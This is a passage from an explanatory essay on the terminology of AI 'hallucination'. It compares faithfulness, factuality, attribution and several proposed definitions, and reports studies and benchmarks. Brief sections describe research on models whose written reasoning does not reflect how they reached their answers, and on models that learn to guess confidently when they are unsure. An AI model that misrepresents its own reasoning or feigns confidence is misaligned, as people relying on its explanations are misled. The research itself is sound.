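Some smaller organisations have gone further than AP, though the Inclusive Naming Initiative's entry on "hallucinate" is advice rather than a ban. Tech Policy Press more or less follows a research centre's principles, according to its *Choosing Our Words Carefully*. One of them is to attribute agency to the people who build and use a technology, never to the technology itself. Under that principle, a reporter would have to write that a lawyer had filed a nonexistent citation after using ChatGPT.

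There is little sign that courts or major journals are making rules about the word, and it remains in common use. Pantsar and Fabry note that OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its GPT-4 technical report that "hallucinations" might suggest human qualities, but kept using the word. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) uses the plain word "error" in its headline, but its text describes lawyers who submitted documents containing "AI hallucinations".

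## Faithfulness and factuality as a vocabulary

Researchers who build and test summarising programs use the terms "faithfulness" and "factuality", which avoid the argument about minds. An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, even if the source is wrong. It is factual if it agrees with the facts about the world, even if no source states them. Both terms describe how an output relates to whatever it is checked against, so using them requires no opinion about what happened inside the model. To judge whether a summary is faithful, for example, a reader compares it with the article.

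Most of the rival terms describe the speaker as well as the text. People who hallucinate perceive something, people who confabulate fill a gap in memory, and bullshitters don't care about the truth. "Unfaithful" can describe a copy or a translation without implying anything about a mind, although it has a moral sense when it describes a husband or wife. "Error" is just as neutral, but it doesn't specify whether a summary conflicts with the article it summarizes or with facts about the world.

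### Four combinations

An output can have either property without the other. Ji and colleagues use a short source text about Ebola that happens to illustrate every combination. According to the text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, "five years after the initial outbreak in 2014". The approval date is right, but the outbreak date, read literally, is wrong because the first known outbreaks were in 1976.

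| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the text** | "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." | "The first outbreak of Ebola was in 2014." |
| **Unfaithful to the text** | "The first outbreaks of Ebola were in 1976." | "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021." |

The two false sentences need different remedies. Even a perfect summarising program would repeat the wrong outbreak date, so somebody has to correct the source text. The wrong approval date is a fault in the summary, since the source has the right one. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition of "hallucinate", to produce false information, covers both errors without distinguishing between them.

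The sentence about 1976 is correct for a reader who wants to know about Ebola, but wrong for one who wants to know what the text claimed. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), a paper on making models keep to the text they receive, notes that this text may conflict with what a model learned in training, and treats departures from the text as the failure. This makes sense for a chatbot that answers from a company's refund policy, since customers need to know that company's policy rather than what such policies usually contain. It makes less sense for a medical chatbot that has retrieved an outdated guideline.

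### A study of news summaries

Researchers were already using "faithfulness" when they began to separate it from factuality. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) described a "faithfulness problem" in automatic summaries and reported a design that reduced fake summaries by 80% on one collection of texts. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) then measured the two properties separately. The programs it tested are now several generations old, so its figures are not a guide to current models.

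Maynez and colleagues used a collection of BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence introduction by the journalist who wrote it. The programs learned to produce this sentence from the rest of the text. For 500 articles, the researchers took the journalist's sentence and one from each of four programs, for a total of 2,500 summaries. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article and marked any words that the article did not support.

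The annotators also sorted the marked words into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, while an extrinsic one brings in material from elsewhere. One article reported that the politician Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, and named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One program's summary mentioned "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This was intrinsic, because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article but the program combined them wrongly. Another program called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which was extrinsic because the article mentions no Nigel.

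The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word. The last column adds the unfaithful summaries that annotators later found to be true.

| Author of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
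| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| Transformer pretrained on general text | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | not assessed |

By this measure, two of the four programs were more faithful than the journalists, because the introduction to a news story often contains facts that the rest doesn't repeat. A journalist might also write "President Obama" above an article that mentions both Obama and the presidency but never states that he holds the office. A summary can therefore score low for faithfulness and still be reliable, since the writer may have known something the article left out.

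Annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the programs' additions were true in the 1,869 program-written summaries that contained a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues concluded that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The pretrained program had the largest share of summaries that were unfaithful but true, at 7.8%, which they attributed to background knowledge it had picked up from general text. They thought true additions were acceptable if they improved the summary, but acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on this.

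The 90% figure is partly due to strict counting. An unfaithful summary counted as true only if all three annotators judged it true, and a single false detail made the whole summary false. One summary in the paper correctly added that the mayoral election was in 2016, but it counted as false because it also named a Conservative politician, "Zac Goldwin", who did not exist.

### True statements among the hallucinations

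Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, counted individual names, dates, places and numbers instead of whole summaries. They labelled all 2,838 such items in 800 summaries that BART, another pretrained program, generated from BBC articles.

| Label | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
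| Not in the article, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and not true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misuse of something in the article | 55 | 1.9% |

Slightly more than half of the items from outside the article were true. In one case, an article referred only to "Mr Juncker", and the program's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct at the time, and many readers would have needed them. The actual share of true items may be higher, because the annotators labelled an item as not true if they could find nothing online to confirm or refute it. The study didn't cover additions that involve no name or number, such as an invented reason for an event.

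This matters to developers because a program that used only information from the article would leave out Juncker's title along with the falsehoods. Cao and colleagues therefore built a detector for the false items and penalised only those during training. The summaries became significantly more factual without becoming closer copies of the articles.

Cao and colleagues called the true additions "factual hallucinations". The phrase makes sense if a hallucination is anything the source doesn't support, but is contradictory if a hallucination is false information. Ji and colleagues reported that most researchers were wary of such additions, because readers cannot verify them from the source. They found less tolerance for them in summarising than in open-ended conversation, where developers also want a program to be engaging.

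The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have been less stable than those of "faithful" and "factual". For Maynez and colleagues, the difference depended on where the material came from. Ji and colleagues made it depend on whether the source contradicts the output, and their example of an intrinsic hallucination was the sentence that dates the Ebola vaccine to 2021. But the year 2021 doesn't appear in the source, so the sentence looks extrinsic by the older test. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, changed the meaning again by restricting "extrinsic" to output that neither the source nor outside knowledge can verify. Juncker's title would no longer count as extrinsic, because anyone can look it up. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes extrinsic hallucinations as "unverifiable fabrications" and cites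 Ji and colleagues, who had stressed that some extrinsic hallucinations are true.

### Attribution and groundedness

Faithfulness requires a source, and people who ask a chatbot a question usually don't supply one. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a way to deal with this. A claim has the property of attribution if someone can trace it to an identified source that supports it. Their test, called Attributable to Identified Sources, has two conditions for a statement $s$:

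1. The system supplies, along with $s$, one or more passages $P$ from some collection of texts, such as Wikipedia.
2. An ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to $P$, $s$."

In their main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system answers, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check this sentence without the conversation, so the annotator first spells out that it means George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. A Wikipedia passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The passage doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from these dates and agree that, according to the passage, he was 25.

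The annotator also has to judge each statement as of a particular date. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true now but was false in 2010.

How much a reader may infer is a matter of judgement. Another example gives the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) as support for the claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and some readers won't.

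The two conditions separate errors that people often group together as hallucinated citations. An answer that cites a nonexistent article fails the first condition, since the system has no passage to supply. An answer that cites a real article that doesn't contain the finding fails the second. An answer with no citation also fails the first, even if it is true.

However, a false statement can pass the attribution test if the source supports it. A reader would agree that, according to Ji and colleagues' source text, the first Ebola outbreak was in 2014, although that date is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues intended this result. They avoided absolute judgements about factuality and expected people to assess the source's quality separately. With attribution, readers at least know which source to check.

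"Groundedness" is a closely related term, common in research on conversation, for the extent to which a reply rests on outside evidence. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2022) collected about 12,000 replies from systems trained to converse using background documents, and asked people how far they could attribute each reply to those documents. The name of their test set refers to "grounded interaction" and their title to "attribution", which suggests that they saw little difference between the two terms. The engineering work known as "grounding" does not guarantee grounded replies.

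### When the source counts as the fact

The four-way table depends on a distinction between the source and the world that some researchers don't make. Ji and colleagues mention a paper by Dong and others that measured factual correctness against the source text. "Factuality" then means the same as "faithfulness", so the sentence dating the first Ebola outbreaks to 1976 would be unfactual and the one dating them to 2014 would be factual. Ji and colleagues prefer to keep the terms separate, as Maynez and colleagues did.

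Faithfulness can also be defined to include factuality. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define it as agreement with "the ground truth or source material". This works when the source is right, but when the source is wrong, it is unclear which of the two the output should match. They chose this wording because their review covers question answering as well as summarising, and a question often comes with no source, so a researcher has to find a correct answer elsewhere. They admit that a universal definition is difficult.

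The word "hallucination" went through a similar shift. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) notes that authors often leave the relevant body of knowledge implicit, and it proposes defining the word against an explicit reference world. "Faithfulness" also needs an explicit reference, because readers learn very little from the term if they don't know what the output was supposed to be faithful to.

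Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give the clearest account of how the confusion affects question answering. Test sets for this task usually contain short reference answers. Let $R$ be the reference answers to a question and $c$ any claim in the model's answer. Write $R \models c$ if the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ if it contradicts the claim. There are then two possible rules for deciding that an answer contains a hallucination:

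$$\text{Reference faithfulness:}\quad R \not\models c \ \text{ for some claim } c$$

$$\text{Factual correctness:}\quad R \models \neg c, \ \text{ or } c \text{ is specific and untrue, for some claim } c$$

Suppose the question is when George Harrison's first solo album came out, and the reference answer is "1968". Both rules accept "1968" and reject "1971", and both reject an answer that gives the right year but adds a false detail. Only the first rule counts the more informative answer "November 1968" as a hallucination, because the month is correct but isn't in the reference.

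The second rule still relies on the reference more than its name suggests. If a test set wrongly gave 2014 as the year of the first Ebola outbreak, "1976" would be a hallucination because it contradicts the reference, and "2014" would be one because it is untrue, so no answer that named a year could pass. In practice, the annotators compared an answer with the reference first and looked elsewhere only if this didn't settle the matter, so they might well have accepted "2014". Valjakka and colleagues object to tests that are presented as measures of factual correctness but use faithfulness as the standard. They don't object to that standard for summaries, where faithfulness is often what researchers want to measure.

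### "Faithfulness hallucination"

Several surveys used the newer terms to name kinds of hallucination, rather than to replace the word as its critics might have hoped. In a survey that first appeared in 2023, Huang and colleagues argued that the older division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations suited programs with a single task, whereas people use chatbots for almost anything. They divided hallucinations into two main types.

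A "factuality hallucination" conflicts with the facts or has no basis in them. For example, a model might credit Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, or claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A "faithfulness hallucination" can take three forms:

- In instruction inconsistency, the model does something other than what the user asked. Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, it replies that the capital is Paris.
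- In context inconsistency, the output conflicts with a supplied text. The text traces the Nile to the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary traces it to mountain ranges.
- In logical inconsistency, the output conflicts with itself. The model correctly reduces an equation to $2x = 8$ and then concludes that $x = 3$.

Only the mistake about the Nile is unfaithful in Maynez and colleagues' sense. The reply about Paris is true and contradicts no document, and ordinary speakers would call it a misunderstanding. The error in the equation doesn't involve a source document either. Huang and colleagues could reply that in each case the output conflicts with something it should agree with, whether an instruction, a document or an earlier line. Grouping these errors together is reasonable, but a person who hears only "faithfulness hallucination" can't tell which of them occurred.

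Later work has applied the label less consistently. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) applies it to any response that fails to follow one of the user's instructions, even if every statement in it is correct. *HalluScore* (2026), a set of test questions, applies it to answers that misinterpret the question. *HalluScan* (2026) has a separate category, "instruction hallucination", for failures to follow the user's requirements. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, keep three forms much like those of Huang and colleagues. The table shows how each work would classify the case where the model answered the question about France instead of translating it.

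| Work | What the output should agree with | Is the reply about Paris a faithfulness hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Instructions, supplied text and the rest of the output | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Instructions, supplied text and earlier output | Yes |
| *Loki's Dance of Illusions* | Instructions | Yes |
| *HalluScore* | The question and role in the user's prompt | Yes |
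| *HalluScan* | Information in the input | No, it is an instruction hallucination |
| *Context-Fidelity Boosting* | Supplied text | Probably not |

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats these overlapping schemes as a sign that researchers are still working out their categories. It also warns that the lack of standard terms makes hallucination rates hard to compare. For example, two papers could both report a rate of faithfulness hallucination, with one counting false summaries and the other counting ignored instructions.

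Combined labels such as "factuality hallucination" are still more informative than "hallucination" alone, because they identify what the output is judged against. But they don't address objections to the psychiatric metaphor, and "unfaithful summary" or "ignored instruction" would be shorter and clearer.

### Faithful to the model's own reasoning

"Faithfulness" also has an established meaning in research on explaining what models do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Their paper came out within weeks of Maynez and colleagues' paper, but this sense is probably the older one in computing, since Jacovi and Goldberg trace the term "faithful interpretability" to 1985.

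They contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the program reached it. The judge may rely on the explanation because it sounds right, so they think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

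"Faithfulness" is attractive as a replacement for "hallucination" because a summary can be checked against a text that anyone can read. But the word is also used for explanations that agree with a process inside the model, which nobody can observe directly. Maynez and colleagues could ask people to judge whether summaries were faithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating explanations. People can only judge whether an explanation is plausible, since anyone who already understood the model's reasoning wouldn't need it explained.

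Researchers have to use indirect tests instead. Many current models write out reasoning steps before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut this reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Such tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes checking this kind of faithfulness as an open problem.

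An answer can be factual even though the reasoning shown with it is unfaithful. *RFEval* (2026) requires faithful reasoning to support the model's answer and to influence it. Across twelve openly available models, 49.7% of outputs failed at least one of these requirements. Accuracy had only a weak and statistically insignificant association with faithfulness after the analysis controlled for differences between models and tasks.

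The two meanings are close in Huang and colleagues' equation. A model that writes $2x = 8$ and concludes that $x = 3$ commits a "logical inconsistency" in their scheme, and it would probably also fail the first requirement of *RFEval*. Concluding that $x = 4$ would remove the inconsistency, but if the written steps had no influence on the answer, the reasoning would be unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

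Yang and colleagues use both senses of "faithfulness" in one survey, in separate chapters on hallucination and on explaining models. Specialists can usually tell from context which one an author means, but a phrase such as "the model's answer was unfaithful" is ambiguous to everyone else. Adding a word resolves the ambiguity, as when *RFEval* refers to "reasoning faithfulness" and Valjakka and colleagues refer to "reference faithfulness".

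### What the pair leaves out

The terms "unfaithful" and "unfactual" describe a mismatch between an output and a reference without explaining how it came about. Neither term distinguishes an invented journal article from a slip such as a wrong year.

The two terms also leave out how confident the output sounds. A wrong date is just as false when the model warns that it is unsure, but the warning makes the user more likely to check. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* criticises existing research on hallucination for ignoring this difference. *HalluScore* tries to account for it by not counting a cautious answer as a hallucination. It also reserves "hallucination" for unsupported facts about the world and calls any other incorrect output an error, which is hard to reconcile with its labelling of misread questions as faithfulness hallucinations.

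Some departures from a source do much more harm than others. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, considers a program that summarises a doctor's conversation with a patient. The patient may get the wrong treatment if the summary wrongly records that he was vomiting, but the treatment will probably be the same if it wrongly records that his wife was. Both statements are unfaithful and false, so a hospital that counted only unfaithful claims would give them equal weight.

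Omissions are even harder to describe in these terms. A summary that copies the first sentence of an article is perfectly faithful, even if the important news comes further down. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, can be both faithful and factual, as when an assistant repeats only the part of a fund's brochure about its strong returns.

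## The case for keeping the word and defining it

Every replacement for "hallucination" has drawbacks. "Confabulation" is also a psychiatric term, "fabrication" suggests a purpose, "error" covers too much, and "faithfulness" already has a second meaning in research on how models reason. Some researchers conclude that people should keep the word "hallucination" and define it properly. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first posted in December 2025, calls the word "now entrenched" and says that trying to ban or replace it is unrealistic.

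### What the word has in its favour

One advantage of keeping the word is that a single search term finds most of the research on hallucination in translations, summaries, image captions and chatbots. A new word would split the literature between two terms. "Confabulation" would be an especially poor search term because papers use it in nearly opposite senses, although "hallucination" has a similar problem.

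"Hallucination" also implies, as "error" doesn't, that the false text looks real. A spreadsheet's error message is obvious, whereas an invented court case looks just like a real one. This was part of Ji and colleagues' reason for comparing such text to a hallucination. The comparison isn't exact, because a hallucination fools the person who has it, while false text fools the reader. But this is still the best argument for the word, because users most need a name for errors that are hard to notice.

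### Oases that are sometimes there

David Weinberger defends the word for a different reason in his KMWorld column. He compares a language model to a person in a desert who constantly hallucinates oases, some of which happen to exist. On this view, everything a model writes is a hallucination, and most of it happens to be true. Bown used almost the same premise to criticise the word.

Weinberger doesn't think most outputs are true by accident, because even the fiction that models learn from is full of facts. Don Quixote is invented, but the Spain he travels through and the windmills he meets are real.

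He also thinks the other words fit worse. Someone who panics at an imaginary deer in the road believes the deer is there, so that person isn't bullshitting. "Fabricated" doesn't distinguish false answers from true ones, because a model produces both in the same way. "Lying" requires an intention to deceive. Even "mistake" is misleading, in his view. If a student answers a true-or-false test by tossing a coin, it makes little sense to ask how the student got such an easy question wrong.

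The coin is a poor comparison because it is right half the time whatever the question, while a model does better on subjects that people have written about accurately and often. In the student comparison, the teacher still has to mark the answer wrong. Weinberger first prefers "hallucinations" for falsehoods a chatbot makes up, but ends by applying the word to everything a chatbot states, true or false. This second sense has the same drawback as Bown's, so Weinberger's argument gives little support to people who want to keep the word for errors.

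### An audit of what researchers mean

Anyone who wants to keep the word for errors has to deal with the multiple meanings it already has. In *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They found 103 papers published up to April 2024 that focused substantially on hallucination.

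Only 44 of the papers defined the term, and 29 followed an existing framework. 87 papers tried to measure hallucination, so at least 43 did so without defining it. The audit found 31 different frameworks, which combined features such as falsehood, contradiction of the source and confident wording. The emphasis of the definitions depended partly on the task.

| Task | Papers | What definitions tended to emphasise |
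|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 38 | Fluency, false statements, and conflict with the input or lack of support from it |
| Summarising | 16 | Contradicting the source or going beyond it |
| Turning data into text | 14 | The same, with a focus on agreement with the data |
| Translation | 12 | Mostly going beyond the source |
| Captioning images and video | 8 | Contradicting the source, going beyond it, and false statements |
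| Producing extra training data | 8 | Often no definition |
| Other tasks | 7 | A mixture, including nonsense |

The audit itself defines "fluency" as grammatical and semantic incorrectness, and "plausibility" as the degree to which a text appears wrong or unbelievable. These definitions are nearly the opposite of the ordinary meanings, and they conflict with a definition the audit quotes, which describes hallucinations as "plausible-sounding". The slip matters because "hallucination" is supposed to convey fluency and plausibility.

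Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also surveyed 171 people, mostly academics who work on language processing or AI. The respondents' definitions of hallucination fell into 12 frameworks. About 54% of respondents preferred "hallucination" or had no other term to offer. This is weaker support for the word than it sounds, because the question told respondents to write "NA" if they had no alternative in mind.

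About 40% of the remaining responses, or roughly 18% of all respondents, named "fabrication". Kim and colleagues cite a figure of about 40% for "fabrication" that probably comes from this survey. If so, it covers only the people who suggested another word. The question listed "fabrications" and "confabulations" as examples, which may have increased their share. One respondent preferred "fabrication" because "hallucination" suggests human senses, while another preferred "confabulation" because "fabrication" sounds intentional. A third would use "inconsistency" for departures from the instructions or context and keep "hallucination" for false facts.

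The survey also casts some doubt on the claim that the public understands the word. It included 51 researchers who did not specialise in AI. Nearly all had used chatbots or similar programs, but their ideas of what "hallucination" meant varied widely. The most common was false content, which is close to the Cambridge Dictionary's definition. The general public probably understands the word in the same loose way, and may not know that many researchers also apply it to true statements.

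Narayanan Venkit and colleagues thought "hallucination" was inadequate for everything researchers use it to describe. They recommended that authors state which framework they use and that the field agree on definitions for "hallucination" and its rivals, but they didn't choose a replacement. Some later authors have at least set a definition for their own work. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a measure of how reliable users think a model is, responds to the criticism by settling on one term and separating the phenomenon from the quantity the scale measures.

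A written definition can still be flawed. Kees van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) examines existing ways of classifying hallucinations and omissions in the output of programs that turn data into text. It proposes a synthesis based on logic, and concludes that all current thinking about hallucination still has limitations. Logic is useful here because whether a text adds or omits information depends on what the text and its source each imply. The article about vaccine trials doesn't imply that China had started them, so the summary that mentions China adds information. The summary also omits information, because the article implies that the vaccine would be late and the summary doesn't, but the label "hallucination" covers only the addition.

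### A definition with four parts

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* begins with a disagreement. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination, because it contradicts the passage. One who works on general questions might not, because it is true. The paper traces such disagreements to assumptions that researchers leave unstated, and proposes four components to make them explicit:

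- The reference world, $W$, is whatever counts as true for the task. It can be a document, a database, or the rules and current position of a chess game. Formally, it consists of possible states, possible histories (such as earlier instructions) and rules about which combinations are allowed.
- The view function, $V$, selects the part of that world that the model can draw on for a given input.
- The conflict policy, $P$, determines which source of information prevails when two of them disagree.
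- The truth function, $T$, labels each claim true, false or unknown, given the reference world and the conflict policy.

An output $y$, produced in response to an input $x$, is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false:

$$T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false} \quad \text{for some claim } c \text{ in } y$$

Applied to Holmes, this gives each of the two researchers the answer they expect.

| | Reporting what the passage states | Answering about the real world |
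|---|---|---|
| Reference world | The passage | Facts about the real world |
| What the model can draw on | The passage | The passage and what it learned in training |
| Conflict policy | The passage overrides other knowledge | Real-world facts override the passage |
| "Holmes has no real address" | False | True |
| Hallucination? | Yes | No |

The definition requires the researchers to state their assumptions, so that a reader can see that they disagree about the task rather than about the model. It isn't meant to decide which of them is right. Using it would improve on the 59 papers in the audit that left the term undefined. It would also help with claims such as "this technique reduces hallucinations by 40%", which mean little until someone specifies the reference world.

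However, the definition doesn't cover some older uses of the word, because an unknown claim doesn't count as a hallucination. In one of the paper's examples, a model says that Freedonia, the imaginary country in the film *Duck Soup*, has a population of two million. The truth function labels this claim "unknown", so only the model's other claims, about a nonexistent capital, make the output a hallucination. Likewise, the summary that adds China to the vaccine trials contains no hallucination, because the article neither supports nor contradicts the detail. Maynez and colleagues found that most hallucinations in their news summaries were additions of this kind.

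A researcher could classify claims the article doesn't mention by declaring the article complete and treating anything it doesn't state as false. But the truth function would then label Jean-Claude Juncker's correct title "false" because the article omits it. Counting unsupported claims as hallucinations, along with false ones, would be simpler, but it would change the definition.

### The world inside the model

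The paper also describes hallucination as inaccurate *internal* world modelling that becomes visible to the user. It distinguishes this from other faults, such as choosing a poor plan based on correct beliefs. An agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer) hallucinates if it claims to have clicked a button that doesn't exist, but not if it merely clicks the wrong one.

This would make "hallucination" more informative than "false", because the word would identify a cause. But the formal test covers only the output. The paper acknowledges that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements, and that one with a poor picture could avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. An inaccurate internal picture is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for hallucination.

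The formal test and the explanation of the definition conflict most over guesses. The paper separates hallucinations from "incentive or reward errors", in which a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident anyway. If such a model invents a journal article, the formal test counts the claim as a hallucination because it is false, but the explanation excludes it. Such guessing is a leading explanation of why models invent things. OpenAI, for example, argues that the tests used to evaluate models reward guesses over admissions of ignorance.

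### HalluWorld

A clear reference world lets researchers test models without people labelling the answers. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) does this in three settings where a program could work out the correct answers. In the first, a character moves through rooms on a grid, some with fires or floods, and the model answers 839 questions about what is there and what will happen. The second has about 350 questions on chess positions. The third has 529 questions on records of an AI agent doing software tasks by typing commands.

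Some questions are about what the model can currently see. Others require it to remember earlier events, predict or explain effects, combine several pieces of evidence, or recognise that it can't determine the answer. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers from GPT-5.5, which had the lowest overall rate in each setting when it could reason before answering.

| What the question tests | Grid rooms | Chess | Typed commands |
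|---|---|---|---|
| Reading current information | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Remembering earlier events | 5.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Predicting or explaining effects | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Combining evidence | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Recognising that the answer is unknown | 0.1 | not tested | 23.1 |
| Overall | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.9 |

The overall hallucination rates for the grid rooms and the typed commands are similar, but the causes differ. In the grid rooms, the model mainly failed to work out what would happen, while with the typed commands it mainly gave definite answers when it should have said it couldn't tell. Liu and colleagues conclude that an overall hallucination rate mixes distinct kinds of failure. That is also an argument against using a single word for them.

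Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5.5's error rate in chess from 48.3% to 0.3%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on causes and effects in the grid rooms from 19.7% to 24.0%. The models relied too heavily on written information. The conflict policy for the grid rooms was to trust direct observation over notices and signposts, some of which were wrong. In one level, even an accurate notice board raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 28.4% to 42.0%.

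These results are useful whatever the errors are called, but "hallucination" is an odd name for many of them. Miscounting the undefended pieces after two chess moves is a miscalculation. For the typed commands, the models had to answer in a fixed format, such as choosing between "ok" and "fail". A wrong choice between two words isn't fluent text that misleads a reader, so the benchmark applies "hallucination" to errors that lack the feature that best justified keeping the word.

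### Hallucination without factuality

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) narrow the definition of "hallucination". Several of them had worked on the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues, and they object to later work that stretched its source-based definition to cover conflicts with real-world facts. They call an output a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or the current input. They treat factuality as a separate matter, which requires an outside authority on what is true.

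They illustrate the difference with questions about the Summer Olympics, as things stood in December 2024:

- A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. This is out of date, but it matches the training data, so it isn't a hallucination.
- A user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris. This is true of the world, but it contradicts the input, so it is a hallucination.

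Bang and colleagues separate the two because they need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less, but it will have the same information about the Olympics. Giving it newer documents would correct the answer about Tokyo. This is a good reason for developers to keep the categories apart, but the distinction is less helpful to users, who would be surprised to learn that a false answer wasn't a hallucination because it matched something in the training data. Bang and colleagues accept that consequence, since their definition of hallucination excludes any statement that some part of the training data supports, including controversial ones.

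The definition is also hard to apply. Few people outside the company that built a model can search its training data, so Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most models had trained on it. In one test, a program generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and counted wrong or unverifiable answers as hallucinations. But a model could contradict Wikipedia by repeating a claim from another website in its training data, and the test would count that answer as a hallucination even though it isn't one by their definition. In practice, the test measures whether answers agree with Wikipedia, which makes it a fairly ordinary test of factuality.

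Another of their tests avoids this problem with questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. No training data could support a description of it, so any details the model gives are hallucinations in nearly every sense of the word.

Other authors have adopted similar definitions that can classify the same answer differently. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studies models trained in a way that limits what they can reveal about any one training example. It defines a hallucination as a claim that the training data doesn't support, so a correct claim that appears somewhere in that data doesn't count, even if it is missing from the article the model is working from. The answer "Paris" would probably not be a hallucination if the training data mentioned the host city, although Bang and colleagues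 use it as their example of one. The four-part definition can describe both positions by changing the reference world, but it gives no reason to prefer either.

### What the word adds to "false"

A definition broad enough to cover all these uses conveys very little information. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* proposes a formal test that means "containing a claim that is false relative to a stated reference", and this plainer phrase would serve equally well. The paper's requirement to state the reference and the conflict policy is useful, but researchers could follow it just as well when reporting "false claims" or "unsupported claims".

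The word could still be worth keeping if it covered something that the phrase misses. Reiter thinks it should apply to any statement that leads readers to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally true. One of his examples is a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. The formal definition covers this error only if whoever divides the text into claims includes the implied claim that Thomas played for the Grizzlies.

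Reiter also describes a medical summary that records both "no family history of bowel issues" and a father with colon cancer. At least one of these claims must be wrong, but perhaps nobody knows which. If the truth function labels each claim "unknown", the summary contains no hallucination by the formal definition, although a doctor would want to know about the contradiction. A rule for checking claims together would solve this problem and would still be about falsehood.

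Reiter's proposal makes the word depend on its effect on readers, which is close to the original argument for keeping it. The formal definitions leave this effect out, so they would apply equally to an invented court case and to an absurd statement that nobody would believe. A narrower definition, such as Kim and colleagues' proposal to count only confident wrong answers, could restore some of the difference. The word would then mean something more than "false", but researchers would need other names for many of the errors they now call hallucinations.

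## Does the choice of word change what readers believe?

Much of the case against "hallucination" rests on the claim that readers judge a system differently when a writer describes it in human terms. In Scientific American, Hicks and colleagues linked this claim to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see a mind in a program, named after a 1960s chatbot. But ELIZA created that impression by conversing with people, so the effect doesn't show that a journalist's choice of word can do the same.

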